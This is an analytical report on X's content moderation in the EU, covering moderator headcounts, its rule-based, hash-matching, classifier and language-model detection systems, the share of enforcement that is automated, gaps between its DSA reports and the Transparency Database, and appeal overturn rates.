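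The number of users is also uncertain. X's country figures for early 2024 add up to 109.2 million, but it gave 66.1 million for the EU as a whole. The totals differ because X counted logged-out visitors once in each country from which they used the site. heise online's *Finland and Germany remain loyal to X, statistically speaking* warned that the country totals were far too high. Dividing the number of moderators by the larger figure would therefore understate how many moderators X had per user.

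TikTok is the easiest platform to compare because it says whom it includes in its moderator count. Shopifreaks' newsletter article *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) gives 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, an increase of 64, which implies about 3,670 in the second half of 2025. With the 178.3 million EU users that Trujillo and colleagues list, the 2025 figure is about 21 moderators per million users.

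X's 1,059 moderators come to 16 per million EU users if they all work on EU posts and none cover the rest of the world, which is unrealistic. X reported 550 million monthly users worldwide in 2026. If the moderators were spread evenly over all of them, they would come to about two per million, a tenth of TikTok's figure for the EU. The real figure for X's EU users is probably between two and 16 per million, and most likely near the lower end.

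A similar calculation for the other platforms would be of little use. Facebook and Instagram share their moderators, so calculating a figure for each app would count the same people twice. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without assigning them a language and, as Trujillo and colleagues noted, did not explain what they do.

TikTok has also cut moderators. It had 6,354 for the EU in October 2024 and had lost 41% of them by the first half of 2026, while its audience grew. X, which had already made its largest cuts, lost 17% between October 2024 and the end of 2025. Musk's views on moderation therefore can't fully explain why platforms are moving away from human reviewers.

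### How much could these moderators read?

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used the workforce size that Twitter had reported to estimate what share of hateful tweets moderators could review in eight languages. The estimates ranged from about 1% in Spanish to about 25% in German.

These estimates assume that three people review each tweet and that each reviewer gets through 100 tweets an hour. With one reviewer per tweet, the same staff could read three times as many tweets, though accuracy might suffer. German does comparatively well in the model, which is consistent with X's relatively large German-language team.

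Twitter would have had to spend about 16.6% of its annual revenue to hire enough moderators to review 80% of hateful tweets in all eight languages. Cutting users' exposure to such tweets by 80% would have cost 7.9%. The second goal is cheaper because some tweets reach far more people than others, and moderators who review those first prevent more harm per hour.

This somewhat supports Yaccarino's point that X could not enforce its rules without automated tools. But it also means that moderators were already scarce in most languages, and each one who leaves reduces the little review there was.

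### The Commission's questions and X's answer

On 8 May 2024 the European Commission sent X a formal request for information, including internal documents, about its falling number of moderators. The Commission had been investigating X's content moderation, among other things, since December 2023. *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024) cited the cut of almost 20% in moderators and a reduction in coverage from 11 EU languages to seven. X had until 17 May to answer the questions on moderation and generative AI and until 27 May to answer the rest, and the Commission could fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

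X responded publicly within a week. On 14 May, Anna Zizola, who led its EU policy work, told a conference in Brussels that the company had decided after a long assessment to automate more of its moderation. "It's more effective to have automated tools than human resources," she said, according to Kroet (2024) in *X seeks DSA compliance with auto content check, company says*. She said that critics had misread the cuts as a breach of the law, and that X had hired more people for its threat disruption and election teams.

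Zizola presented the smaller team as the result of a deliberate decision to replace people with software, and as an improvement. This went further than anything Yaccarino had told the Senate, where she called human reviewers "essential". X's own trust and safety department had made the assessment, and Kroet's article includes no results from it. Zizola also did not address the loss of four fifths of the safety engineers, who would have had to improve the automated tools.

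X's own table differs from the Commission's figures on which languages X still covered. Kroet reported that X had dropped Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish and kept Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The table that X revised on 31 May lists two Bulgarian speakers, one Latvian speaker and one Polish speaker, but no Dutch speakers. X had lost more moderators than the Commission thought, but by that count it still covered nine EU languages rather than seven, with only one person each for Latvian and Polish.

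The request has not led to a ruling on how many moderators X needs. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue ticks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, which covers the months to February 2026, describes other investigations of X as still open. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the law. The plan described in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) covers transparency and data access but not moderator numbers.

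## How do X's detection systems work?

The automated tools that Anna Zizola called more effective than people are several systems of different ages. X named five of them in answers to Australia's eSafety Commissioner: Botmaker, Smyte, Bulk Media Enforcement, Proactive ToS (terms of service) Models and Reactive ToS Models. Botmaker and Smyte apply rules that staff write. Bulk Media Enforcement looks for copies of images and videos, and the ToS models judge posts that X has not seen before. X has since added large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Grok.

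### Rules that staff write

Twitter's engineers built Botmaker in the early 2010s to fight spam. Staff use it to write small rules, known as bots, that pair a condition with an action. A bot might block any post in which an account less than a day old sends the same link to twenty strangers. Some bots run just before a post goes live and can block it, while slower ones check posts and accounts afterwards.

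Smyte sold software to fight spam, fraud and harassment until Twitter bought the company in 2018. Its software also used rules about how accounts behave, so it probably overlaps with Botmaker.

Staff can write a heuristic quickly, but only after someone notices a new pattern. X (2025) wrote in a risk assessment under the DSA that it talks with outside groups about trends targeting minorities and uses these discussions to update its keywords. The groups include the French Jewish organisation Le CRIF and the free-expression group Article 19.

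A match does not always lead to a penalty. In its October 2024 transparency report, X wrote that it uses heuristics to flag posts for human review, but that these posts "may" get a review before X acts on them. This wording allows for automatic penalties, which Botmaker makes easy to apply because every rule specifies its own action.

### Copies of known images and videos

If a moderator removes a video of a beheading, other users may upload it again hundreds of times. Bulk Media Enforcement matches new uploads against media that X has already judged, using either hashes or embeddings, so that moderators don't have to review every copy.

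An image hash usually survives small changes, such as resizing, but a heavy crop or a large caption can prevent a match. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent what a picture shows. Similar pictures get similar lists, so the software can treat two pictures as a match when their lists are close enough. This method catches more edited copies than hashing does. It can also match a different picture of the same scene, such as a news photograph, so an embedding match is weaker grounds for an automatic penalty.

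Even an exact match shows only that a file is the same as a known one, not why someone posted it. A journalist may post a frame from a terrorist video to report on it, but nobody has an innocent reason to post known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). This difference helps explain why X lets software suspend accounts for known CSAM without human review.

X also uses matching for other material. In its report on terrorist content in 2025, X wrote that it labels "violative hashes" to stop users from sharing removed content again, and uses other signals to find people who return after a suspension. Between July 2024 and June 2025, X finished connecting its tools to StopNCII.org, a service that gives platforms hashes of intimate images so they can block the images.

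### Models that judge new posts

The Proactive ToS Models scan posts that nobody has reported, and the Reactive ToS Models act on posts that users have reported. Both estimate whether a post breaks a rule. Violations are much more common among reported posts, so if the models are equally accurate, a flag on a reported post is more likely to be correct.

The example classifier from the start of this report catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts. When 1% of posts break a rule, its precision is about 45%. If it instead checks 10,000 reported posts, of which 6% break a rule, it correctly flags 480 and wrongly flags 94, so its precision rises to 84%. That 6% is close to the share of reported accounts that Twitter punished in 2018.

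The real gain is probably smaller, because harmless posts that users report resemble violations more often than ordinary posts do. If the classifier flagged 5% of the harmless reported posts, its precision would be 51%.

According to X, a model's inputs can include a post's text, attached images and "other characteristics". The training data comes from random and other samples of posts, and from cases that moderators have reviewed. The random samples matter because moderators normally see a case only after a user or a program has flagged it. A model trained only on those cases would learn little about violations that users and programs had missed.

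### When software acts without a person

X has described several routes from a flag to a penalty, some of them in Yaccarino's answers to the Senate.

| What the software finds | What happens next |
|---|---|
| A file that matches the hash of known CSAM | Software can suspend the account and report it without human review |
| A new image or video that a classifier scores as likely CSAM | A person reviews it |
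| Text about child sexual exploitation | Some tools suspend the account automatically, and others send the case to a person |
| A post that another classifier flags | Either route, depending on the model's record |
| A post that matches a heuristic | A person may review it before X acts |

X can argue for acting quickly because a post that waits a day for a moderator may reach most of its audience before the moderator sees it. X acknowledged that a post remains eligible for recommendation, and can keep gaining readers, until X's systems flag it. Once X labels a post under a relevant policy, it stops recommending the post.

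### How X tests an automation before launch

In its *Response to Ofcom Call for evidence*, Twitter explained that it first tests a proposed rule on samples of potentially abusive tweets. If the rule works as intended, the company changes the product to support it, trains its reviewers and begins enforcing it.

For automated enforcement, X follows a similar procedure, which it set out in its October 2024 report:

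1. X draws a test sample, and reviewers trained in the relevant policy check it item by item.
2. The reviewers confirm that the automation meets an acceptable standard. X called this a standard of "accuracy" in 2024, and X called it one of "precision" in 2025.
3. X estimates how many posts or accounts the automation will affect, a step it calls sizing.
4. After launch, X monitors the automation. Engineers and data scientists investigate if the volume rises or falls sharply against the estimate, or if there is a significant change in how many users complain or how many complaints succeed.

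This procedure is sensible, but a good overall result can hide failures in a small subset of posts. Suppose reviewers check 400 flagged posts and find that 380 break the rule. Precision is then 95%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. If 1% of the flagged posts are in Dutch, the sample contains about four of them. The software could be wrong about all four and still score 95%. To find the problem, X would have to draw a separate Dutch sample and have someone who reads Dutch check it.

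Nor can a sample of flagged posts measure recall.

X can spot problems by estimating how many posts a heuristic will catch and comparing that estimate with the actual number. If a heuristic that X expected to catch 2,000 posts a day suddenly catches 40,000, there may be a wave of spam, or the heuristic may be matching harmless posts that quote a popular song lyric. Appeals can help X tell which, because ordinary users are more likely than spammers to win them.

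Complaints reveal only some kinds of error. Users don't appeal when the software misses their abusive posts, and they can't contest penalties they don't know about. A drop in the number of violations a tool detects might mean that it has begun to miss some, but it could also mean that there is less abuse to find.

In 2025, X said it also checks how often human reviewers agree with automated decisions. This can catch errors that users never appeal, but only if reviewers also see a sample of the cases in which software acted alone.

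Yaccarino acknowledged to the Senate that X's text model for detecting child sexual exploitation had produced false positives. If X followed the steps in this procedure before launching the model, those steps did not prevent the errors. But X noticed them and restricted the model, so its monitoring worked at least in part.

### The safety models in Twitter's 2023 code

In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code that recommends tweets. It included the training code for four safety models, which Twitter described as follows.

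| Model | What it detects |
|---|---|
| pNSFWMedia | Images with adult or pornographic content |
| pNSFWText | Text on adult or sexual topics |
| pToxicity | Insults and certain types of harassment that do not break Twitter's terms |
| pAbuse | Abuse that breaks Twitter's terms, including hate speech and targeted harassment |

Of the four models, only pAbuse is mainly for detecting violations. Twitter permitted consensual adult content, and it described the toxicity model as detecting tweets that users are allowed to post. The other three models therefore help Twitter decide who should see a tweet as much as whether to punish its author. For example, Twitter could show an insult to fewer people because of its toxicity score, even though no moderator would remove it.

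Twitter said it had "several more models and rules" that it would not publish because of the "adversarial nature" of the area, meaning that spammers and abusers would use them to avoid detection. In its announcement, Twitter said it was also withholding the training data and the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Outsiders could therefore see how the company built a model but could not run it on a tweet or count its mistakes.

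The published code also contains visibility filters, which can hide a post, put a warning on it or rank it lower. X still listed the filters and the safety models in its official public code repository in September 2025.

### What X added to the public code in 2026

X published new code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised to publish it again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new feed ranks posts with a model based on Grok.

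The January release revealed where safety checks happen but little about how they work. Codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* explains that the feed checks the posts it has selected against a separate visibility service and drops any that the service has flagged. The service applies a stricter standard to posts from accounts the reader does not follow, so a post can reach its author's followers but not other users.

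The visibility service ran outside the published code, so readers could see that X dropped a post but not why. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the release did not give them the transparency they needed to understand how X works.

Two later releases filled some of the gap. On 15 May X added Grox, a service that analyses the content of posts. X (2026) listed spam detection and "PTOS policy enforcement" among Grox's tasks. Ludovico Bessi, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, listed Grox as one of three parts of the system missing in January. Judging only from the abbreviation, PTOS may stand for "proactive terms of service". If so, Grox now does the work of the Proactive ToS Models that X had named to the Australian regulator.

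On 13 August X released what it called "the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You timeline", Social Media Today reported. *What's missing*, part of an anonymous guide to the code, lists families of safety rules and twenty "Scarecrow" bots among the additions. Scarecrow was also the name of the part of Botmaker, an older system, that checked tweets before they appeared. X apparently still uses hand-written rules from Botmaker alongside its newest models.

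The same guide lists what X left out, including some rule files, the live ranking model's weights, and the prompts (written instructions for a language model). X also replaced several of the severity cutoffs that determine how bad a post must be before X limits it with the placeholder 9.99.

X released a tool called Under the Hood at the same time. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, users who have posted at least ten times in a month can download a file of the labels that X applied to their account or posts over the past calendar month. X first offered the tool to a small test group. Roboin Blog (2026), whose author had access by 31 August, quotes X as describing the contents as "aggregate stats". Users may therefore learn that X limited some of their posts without learning which ones.

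### Where X uses language models

In its report on terrorist content in 2025, X wrote that it detects and moderates violations through a "hybrid system" of machine learning models, heuristics and large language models. It did not name the language models, say which decisions they make or describe any tests of them.

Unlike the classifiers described above, a language model can apply a rule written in plain words without first being trained on thousands of labelled examples, and it can process a whole conversation in many languages. When the rule changes, staff can rewrite the prompt instead of training a new model. These advantages are useful for judging insults and threats, where context matters most. The model still needs testing because it can misinterpret a joke or apply the rule differently from X's reviewers.

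The August code is more informative than X's report, at least about spam. The most detailed account is Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, in which the blogger Clayton Bax traced how X handles replies that look like coordinated spam:

1. Software decides whether to examine the reply at all. It skips replies under posts by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers and replies near the top of a thread. It also skips replies by government accounts or by accounts with a high internal reputation score.
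2. A language model reads the thread and picks out the posts that look like coordinated spam. The code refers to a model from Gemma, a family of models that Google makes freely available.
3. Hand-written rules check the result. They discard it if the model did not flag the newest reply, if it flagged only one post, or if the author of the original post had already replied to the suspected spammer.
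4. If the result survives, software sets the reply's ranking score to zero and applies a label that can limit its reach.

The enforcement is automated and the penalty is light. As Bax put it in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, the language model proposes candidates and fixed code decides. Because the model cannot penalise anyone on its own, the checks in step 3 should raise precision, but they also lower recall by letting a lone spammer through.

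The exemptions in step 1 are harder to defend on grounds of accuracy. Bax accepted that X might reasonably use its computing power where posts have the most readers. But the exemptions give people with small accounts less protection from spam, and X set that policy with a number in the code rather than in a published rule.

Another part of the system uses Grok itself to score replies in threads where at least one participant has more than 15,000 followers. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, a small version of Grok 4 gives each reply a score from zero to three, with a version of Grok 4.1 as backup. A score of zero triggers the same label.

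Government accounts and those with high reputation scores are exempt from the label, but the code still saves their ranking score of zero. X could therefore demote one of these accounts' replies without a label for Under the Hood to display. Bax had not seen the tool's output and said he would correct the claim if the output included ranking scores.

Bax's reading covers one part of the code, and nobody outside X can confirm that the live site runs the same version. The evidence that language models enforce other rules is weaker. Bax noticed that the code in the PTOS folder also uses a Gemma model, which fits X's statement about a hybrid system but does not show what penalties follow.

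X also uses Grok instead of older rule-based filters to score posts for advertisers, according to PPC Land's *Grok is now a brand safety tool*. The scores determine which posts an ad may appear beside. They do not penalize the author, so this use of Grok is not evidence that it moderates X.

### Why fewer moderators could weaken the automation

X's account of its systems suggests that it cannot simply replace moderators with software. Moderators label the posts that train the models, check the test samples before launch and make the decisions X uses to monitor the software afterwards. Cutting moderators may therefore also reduce the information that keeps X's automation accurate. X has not published data that would show whether this has happened, so it remains an inference from how the systems work.

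Even a finished model needs new labels, because slang changes and abusers learn which words to avoid. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* describes another set of toxicity classifiers, whose developers warned that they were likely to fail on unfamiliar examples. One classifier gave the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.7%. X's models may be better, but any model trained on old decisions can make this kind of mistake.

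Having fewer reviewers could also make it harder for X to notice errors in its detection software. Suppose a classifier begins to suspend users who broke no rules, and X has too few staff to read their appeals carefully. If the staff reject most appeals to clear the backlog, the share of successful appeals will fall, and X's monitoring could show an improvement while the software gets worse.

X listed "language specialisation" and "resource allocation" among the possible causes of wrong flags and missed violations. It also said it meets weekly to adjust the number of moderators according to incoming cases, response targets, backlogs and risk, but it did not include the need for training labels among these factors. If software takes over more of the queue, X may conclude that it needs fewer moderators, although it still needs their decisions to train and check the software.

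There are good replies to this argument. Labelling takes much less work than moderating the whole site. Three people who each label 100 posts an hour could all label the same 10,000 posts in a combined 300 hours, less than 1% of the hours X's 1,059 moderators work in a week. Language models also reduce the need for training labels. A smaller team could also produce better labels. X now has moderators answer a fixed series of questions about each post before deciding, which it says reduces bias and makes enforcement more consistent.

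These replies are strong for English, where X has plenty of reviewers, and much weaker for languages where it lists one moderator or none. A language model may be able to read Dutch, but X needs a person who reads Dutch to check whether the model is right. X could hire outside specialists for this, and its policy and legal specialists may already do some of it.

Between April and October 2024, X lost many of the moderators whose primary language was Portuguese or Spanish and gained French and German speakers. If X's automation depends on local moderators, its precision and recall should have worsened in Portuguese and Spanish relative to French and German, perhaps after a delay. To test this, independent reviewers would need random samples of posts in each language from before and after the change, including posts the software did not flag, and the software's decision on each post. Moderators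 who speak Portuguese or Spanish as a secondary language may have made up some of the loss, so X would also have to disclose how many labels it collected in each language and when it last retrained each model.

### What X has not published

X has not published its models' decision thresholds, the precision an automation must reach before launch, the size of its test samples, its recall, or the rate at which reviewers agree with the software. Its October 2024 report used appeals and successful appeals as a proxy for the possible error rate, and its later accuracy figures leave out most EU languages.

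X has a sound reason to keep some of these details secret. A spammer who knew the exact threshold could write posts that score just below it, and one who had the prompts could test messages against them until one got through. According to a comment that Onyx Digital Intelligence found in the August code, X excluded the prompts "to reduce gameability of the system".

The same reason does not justify withholding recall or the agreement rate. Knowing that a classifier catches 60% of hateful posts in Spanish would not tell anyone how to write a post it misses. X may not have measured its recall, but it already collects the agreement rate and could publish it for each rule and language without revealing how its models work.

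## How much of X's enforcement is automated?

X keeps its decision thresholds secret, but its DSA reports include the number of penalties that software applied without human involvement. In the EU in 2024, the automated share ranged from 40% to 99.8%, depending on the type of penalty and whether spam is counted.

### France, with and without spam

The most detailed figures cover April to September 2024. For each country and rule, X separates violations it found itself from violations that users reported, and penalties that software applied from penalties that a person decided.

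In France, software suspended 16,170,433 accounts for platform manipulation and spam in those six months, and people suspended another 6,564. That is more than the number of logged-in monthly users X had there, which was about 13 million. This is possible because spammers open accounts in bulk, and X presumably catches many of them soon after they sign up.

| Penalty in France, April to September 2024 (rounded) | Software alone | A person decided | Automated share |
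|---|---|---|---|
| All suspensions | 16,226,000 | 39,200 | 99.8% |
| Suspensions except spam | 55,500 | 32,600 | 63% |
| Suspensions except spam and child sexual exploitation | 22,700 | 31,300 | 42% |
| Posts removed | 55,100 | 70,200 | 44% |
| Restricted-reach labels | 39,500 | 22,100 | 64% |

The first row is useful for judging how X fights bots but almost useless for judging how it handles threats or insults, for which the lower rows are a better guide. Spam enforcement can still affect ordinary users. If software were wrong in one in a thousand spam suspensions, it would have suspended about 16,000 innocent French accounts, half as many as people suspended for all other reasons combined.

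The automated share of labels also varies by rule. Software applied 39,454 labels for hateful conduct in France and people applied 16,952, so 70% were automated. People applied all the labels for abuse and for violent speech.

The automated share also varies by country. Software made about 64% of the removals for violent speech in France and 65% in Spain, but only 34% in Germany. Moderators removed almost the same number of violent posts in France (about 22,400) and Germany (about 22,300), but software removed 39,291 in France and 11,505 in Germany. X doesn't explain the difference. Its tools may work better in French, or one heuristic may have matched a phrase that was common in French posts.

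### Which rules does software enforce alone?

Adding up all 27 EU countries gives the automated share for each combination of rule and penalty.

| Rule | Labels | Removals | Suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 71% | 4% | 0% |
| Violent speech | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Abuse and harassment | 0% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Sensitive media (such as pornography or gore) | None listed | 79% | 45% |
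| Misleading and deceptive identities | None listed | 0% | 77% |

Two rules, on violent speech and sensitive media, account for 98% of automated removals. For abuse and harassment, software removed 236 posts and people removed about 103,700. This fits the usual view that insults are hard for software to judge.

In a letter to a UK House of Commons committee, Fernández (2026), X's director of global government affairs, wrote that when X decides what to automate, it sets the precision it requires by weighing the likely number of wrong penalties against how easily it can reverse them and how serious it would be to miss a violation.

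Software enforced the hateful conduct rule mostly through labels, a light penalty. It applied 271,531 labels but removed only 130 posts and suspended nobody. Violent speech fits this pattern less well, since people decided every label while software made half of the removals, a heavier penalty. One possible reason is that software handles explicit threats, which X removes, and people handle ambiguous posts, which X may only label.

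Some removals counted as automated also depend on human judgement, such as when Bulk Media Enforcement removes a copy of a video that a moderator has already judged. X does not publish how many removals were of this kind.

X could not identify the rule behind many automated suspensions. Of the roughly 298,000 automated suspensions in the EU that were not for spam, X put 78,235, or 26%, under "Other". X explained in its previous report that this category covers "workflow exceptions and tooling inconsistencies" that prevent it from identifying the rule.

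### Software rarely passes a post to a person

X still says, as Twitter did before the sale, that its systems surface content to human moderators. But its EU figures now include almost no removals made this way.

From 21 October 2023 to 31 March 2024, X removed 33,849 posts that it had detected itself and that a person then reviewed. Nearly all of them, 31,561, were sensitive media. In the next six months, X removed only a few hundred such posts, seven of them sensitive media. In almost every other removal, either X found the post and software removed it, or a user reported the post and a person removed it.

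Human moderators still impose some other penalties without a user report. They applied about 22,000 labels this way, 5% of all labels, and suspended 4,677 accounts for child sexual exploitation.

Part of the drop may come from a change in how X categorizes cases, since X moved those 4,677 suspensions out of the "user report" category in the same report. If the drop is real, software now either acts alone or leaves a post for users to find, and moderators see far fewer of the uncertain cases most useful for training a classifier.

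### People still close most reports of illegal content

Users in the EU can report a post as illegal, which obliges X to decide whether to act. In the period to March 2024, people closed 243,830 of these reports and software closed 1,764, or 0.7%. X wrote that it lets software close a report only if the reporter can no longer see the post or shows "bad actor patterns", which presumably include sending false reports in bulk. In all but 17 of the 1,764 cases, X recorded that it found no violation.

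The next six months were similar. X received 134,170 reports of illegal or harmful speech, and software closed nine of them.

These figures don't cover the much larger number of complaints under X's own rules. According to its global transparency report, X received 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024, suspended 5.3 million accounts, and removed or labelled 10.7 million posts. The suspension figure must exclude spam accounts, because software suspended about 80 million of those in the EU alone between April and September.

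Moderators could not have read all 224 million reports one by one. Suppose X had 1,500 moderators, roughly the average of its counts for March and September 2024, and each read 100 reports an hour for 40 hours a week. They would get through 156 million in half a year if they did nothing else, leaving at least 68 million. X may have grouped duplicate reports about the same post, dismissed some automatically or left some unread.

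X told the Australian regulator that it has models for posts that users report, yet the EU tables on enforcement of X's own rules list no automated penalties after user reports. The models may mostly sort reports or dismiss them. Automatic dismissals would not appear in those tables, which count only penalties.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

X's two reports for 2024 use similar categories, so their totals for the EU can be compared.

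| Automated share in the EU | 21 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | April to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All suspensions | 95% | 99.8% |
| Suspensions except spam | 48% | 70% |
| Posts removed | 36% | 40% |
| Restricted-reach labels | 87% | 63% |
| All three penalties together | 93% | 99% |

In May 2024, near the start of the second period, Anna Zizola said X had decided to automate more of its moderation. The suspension figures support her statement. Most of the rise in the automated share of non-spam suspensions comes from child sexual exploitation cases, where the share went from 54% to 96%. Excluding those cases, the share still rose from 41% to 55%.

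Labeling, by contrast, became less automated. Software applied 38% fewer labels, while the number applied by people more than doubled, from 65,510 to 156,101. The increase is surprising because X lost about a quarter of its moderators between the two reports.

Fewer people may have managed this because they had less spam to handle. People suspended 393,494 accounts for spam in the first period and 18,812 in the second, while manual removals hardly changed. Software seems to have taken over the spam cases and left moderators more time for hateful posts, as X's leaders said they wanted. But X may also have raised the threshold for its hateful-conduct classifier, so that more posts stayed up until a user reported them.

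The number of automated spam suspensions rose from 10.8 million to 79.9 million. The second figure is the total of separate country figures, so it may be too high if X counted some accounts in more than one country. Fernández wrote that X suspended 465.9 million accounts worldwide for platform manipulation and spam in the year to September 2024. He gave a figure of 282.6 million for the following year, but under the heading "Multiple Accounts and Coordination". X's current policy lists several kinds of spam separately from that heading, so the apparent 39% drop may only reflect the new categories.

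#### The new format

The first reports in the EU's common format cover the second half of 2025. Maynard compared them in *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*. X reported 20,868,183 actions under its own rules that did not follow an official order or a report of illegal content. It marked 19,492,478 of them, or 93.4%, as solely automated.

That is less than the 99% for April to September 2024, but the drop does not mean that X went back to using people, because the combined share mostly depends on the amount of spam. X's software took 11.6 million actions in the first period, 80.7 million in the second and 19.5 million in the second half of 2025. The remaining actions numbered 0.9 million, 0.6 million and 1.4 million. If a wave of spam doubles the number of automated suspensions, the automated share rises even if X handles all other posts as before.

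The new format also blurs the distinction between detection and enforcement. The heading of the column that gives 93.4% refers to measures taken "after detection with solely automated means", but the column's instructions specify measures taken "solely using automated means". A platform could include posts that software found and a person removed if it followed the heading, but not if it followed the instructions.

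X is not unusual by this measure. TikTok reported 85%, Facebook 87% and YouTube 99%. Comparisons are rough because platforms may have interpreted the column differently, and each has a different amount of spam.

### Why does the EU database show no automation at X?

The DSA Transparency Database gives the opposite impression. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, collected every statement of reasons that eight social networks filed in the database's first two months, from 25 September to 25 November 2023. They left out decisions about posts from before 25 August, when the law began to apply to the largest platforms. Of the remaining 156 million statements, X filed about 270,000, or 0.17%. TikTok filed more than 350 times as many per user.

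X marked all of its decisions as not automated. It also marked all of them as concerning illegal content, while every other platform attributed more than 99% of its decisions to violations of its own terms. X described 99.83% of the material as "synthetic media", a category meant for artificially generated content. This cannot be right, because X users mostly post ordinary text and pictures. Where nearly every entry in a field has the same implausible value, X's software most likely fills it in by default.

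Later studies found the same problem. Trujillo and colleagues checked the statements from the first 100 days against the platforms' own reports and found the most inconsistencies at X. Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, combined a legal analysis with a sample of 131 million statements from all the largest platforms, including shops and app stores. They concluded that the database's reliance on self-reporting limits transparency. Three platforms, X, Facebook and Instagram, disclosed extensive automation in their reports but not in their statements.

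*Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) used 439 million statements, but a larger sample does not solve this, because each statement is still a platform's own description of what it did.

#### Two sets of figures for the same six months

The newest comparison covers the second half of 2025, after the EU had aligned the database with the common report format. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million statements and compared them with the platforms' reports.

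| X, second half of 2025 | X's report | DSA Transparency Database |
|---|---|---|
| Actions on X's own initiative under its rules | 20.87 million | 0 |
| Actions after users reported illegal content | 388,095 | 0 |
| All statements of reasons | Not applicable | About 220,000, all attributed to other notifications |
| Automation | 93.4% of own-initiative actions | Nearly none |

Much of the gap comes from what X chooses to file. It submits statements only about illegal content, and it told the EU that it takes no action against illegal content on its own initiative. As a result, the database contains none of X's own-initiative enforcement, which is where its automation is used.

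The law does not allow such a narrow selection, because platforms must also file statements when they enforce their own terms. Decisions based on those terms made up 99% of the platforms' total in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission. The DSA exempts deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, which probably covers much of X's spam. But in six months of 2024 X took nearly 1.4 million actions in the EU that were unrelated to spam, over six times the number of statements it filed for the second half of 2025.

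The timing of X's decisions makes it hard to accept that the statements it does file are accurate. X could argue that they are, because they concern illegal content that somebody reported, and its own figures show that people handle almost all such reports. But X dated practically every decision to the day the user created the post, which Trujillo and colleagues called implausible for a process without automation. Moderators can be quick, but users don't report every illegal post on the day it appears.

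The subjects of the early statements also suggest that at least some of them may describe automated removals that X filed as manual decisions about illegal content. In the autumn of 2023, 86% of the statements concerned violence or pornography. Those subjects accounted for only about 11% of the actions X took on reports of illegal content between October 2023 and March 2024. But violent speech and sensitive media made up 72% of the posts X removed under its own rules in that period, and 98% of those that software removed alone. The categories and dates do not match exactly, and only X could confirm how it filed these removals.

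Trujillo and colleagues suggest that separate teams at X produce the two sets of figures. They rated reporting quality on a scale from one to five. X's database entries scored 1.0, the lowest of the eight platforms, while its report scored 4.67, tied with Facebook and Instagram for the highest. X filed almost nothing in the database for the first 56 days of the period. From then on, it typically submitted a statement about a month after the decision.

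X's reports are therefore the better evidence of how much of its enforcement it automates. However, outsiders cannot check them against the database, which was partly meant to allow such checks.

### Did the automated share rise after 2022?

No figures directly show how much of X's enforcement is automated, because Twitter's percentages measured detection rather than enforcement. By that measure, automation rose slightly. In July 2021, Twitter said that technology had detected 65% of the abusive content the company acted on. It later told Australia's eSafety Commissioner that its tools had detected 71% of the 1.4 million tweets it judged hateful between October 2022 and May 2023.

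Abusive and hateful tweets are overlapping but different categories, so the difference of six percentage points could easily come from comparing different kinds of tweets. The share detected automatically had also been rising for years before Musk bought the company, from 38% in early 2019. If the two figures are comparable, that share grew more slowly around the time of the sale than before.

Comparable enforcement figures begin a year after the sale. Automation increased for suspensions during 2024, rose slightly for removals and fell for labels. The labels began only in April 2023, so they have no earlier share for comparison. Spam enforcement was already almost entirely automated in 2019.

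Moderators' workload is indirect evidence of a longer-term rise in automation. In the first half of 2022 Twitter made users remove 6.6 million pieces of content and suspended 1.6 million accounts. In the first half of 2024 X took 16 million such actions, nearly twice as many, although the number of moderators had fallen from 2,720 in October 2022 to 1,726 in March 2024. Actions per moderator therefore roughly tripled, from about 3,000 to 9,300.

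Software probably did much of the extra work, but the ratio makes the change look larger than it was. The 2024 total includes labels, which are quicker to apply than removals that users must carry out themselves. X has also revised its rules since 2022, and moderators who answer a fixed series of questions may now decide faster. An unknown share of Twitter's 8.2 million actions in 2022 was already automated, so even an exact count of automated actions in 2024 would not show how much the automated share had grown.

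## How often are X's automated decisions wrong?

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. For April to September 2024, X responded by reporting how many appeals it received and how many succeeded. It also gave rates for each rule and language, listing decisions by software and by people separately.

Judged by successful appeals, software did badly on hateful posts and people did somewhat better. When users appealed against restricted-reach labels that software had applied for hateful conduct, X reversed 57% of them in English, 69% in French and 61% in German. For labels that people applied under the same rule, X reversed 45%, 53% and 45%. These rates cover only appealed labels, which are a few percent of all labels.

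### How many appeals succeeded?

X's totals for the EU combine decisions by software and by people.

| Type of decision, April to September 2024 | Appeals | Reversed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspensions | 236,825 | 59,054 | 25% |
| Actions on posts | 30,884 | 2,756 | 9% |
| Restricted-reach labels | 16,521 | 7,651 | 46% |
| Sensitive media actions | 2,475 | 1,772 | 72% |
| Restrictions on live features | 1,797 | 1 | 0.1% |

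X reversed about 71,000 decisions in all, a quarter of those that users appealed. That share is slightly below the average for platforms under the DSA, which the European Commission says have reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions since the law took effect.

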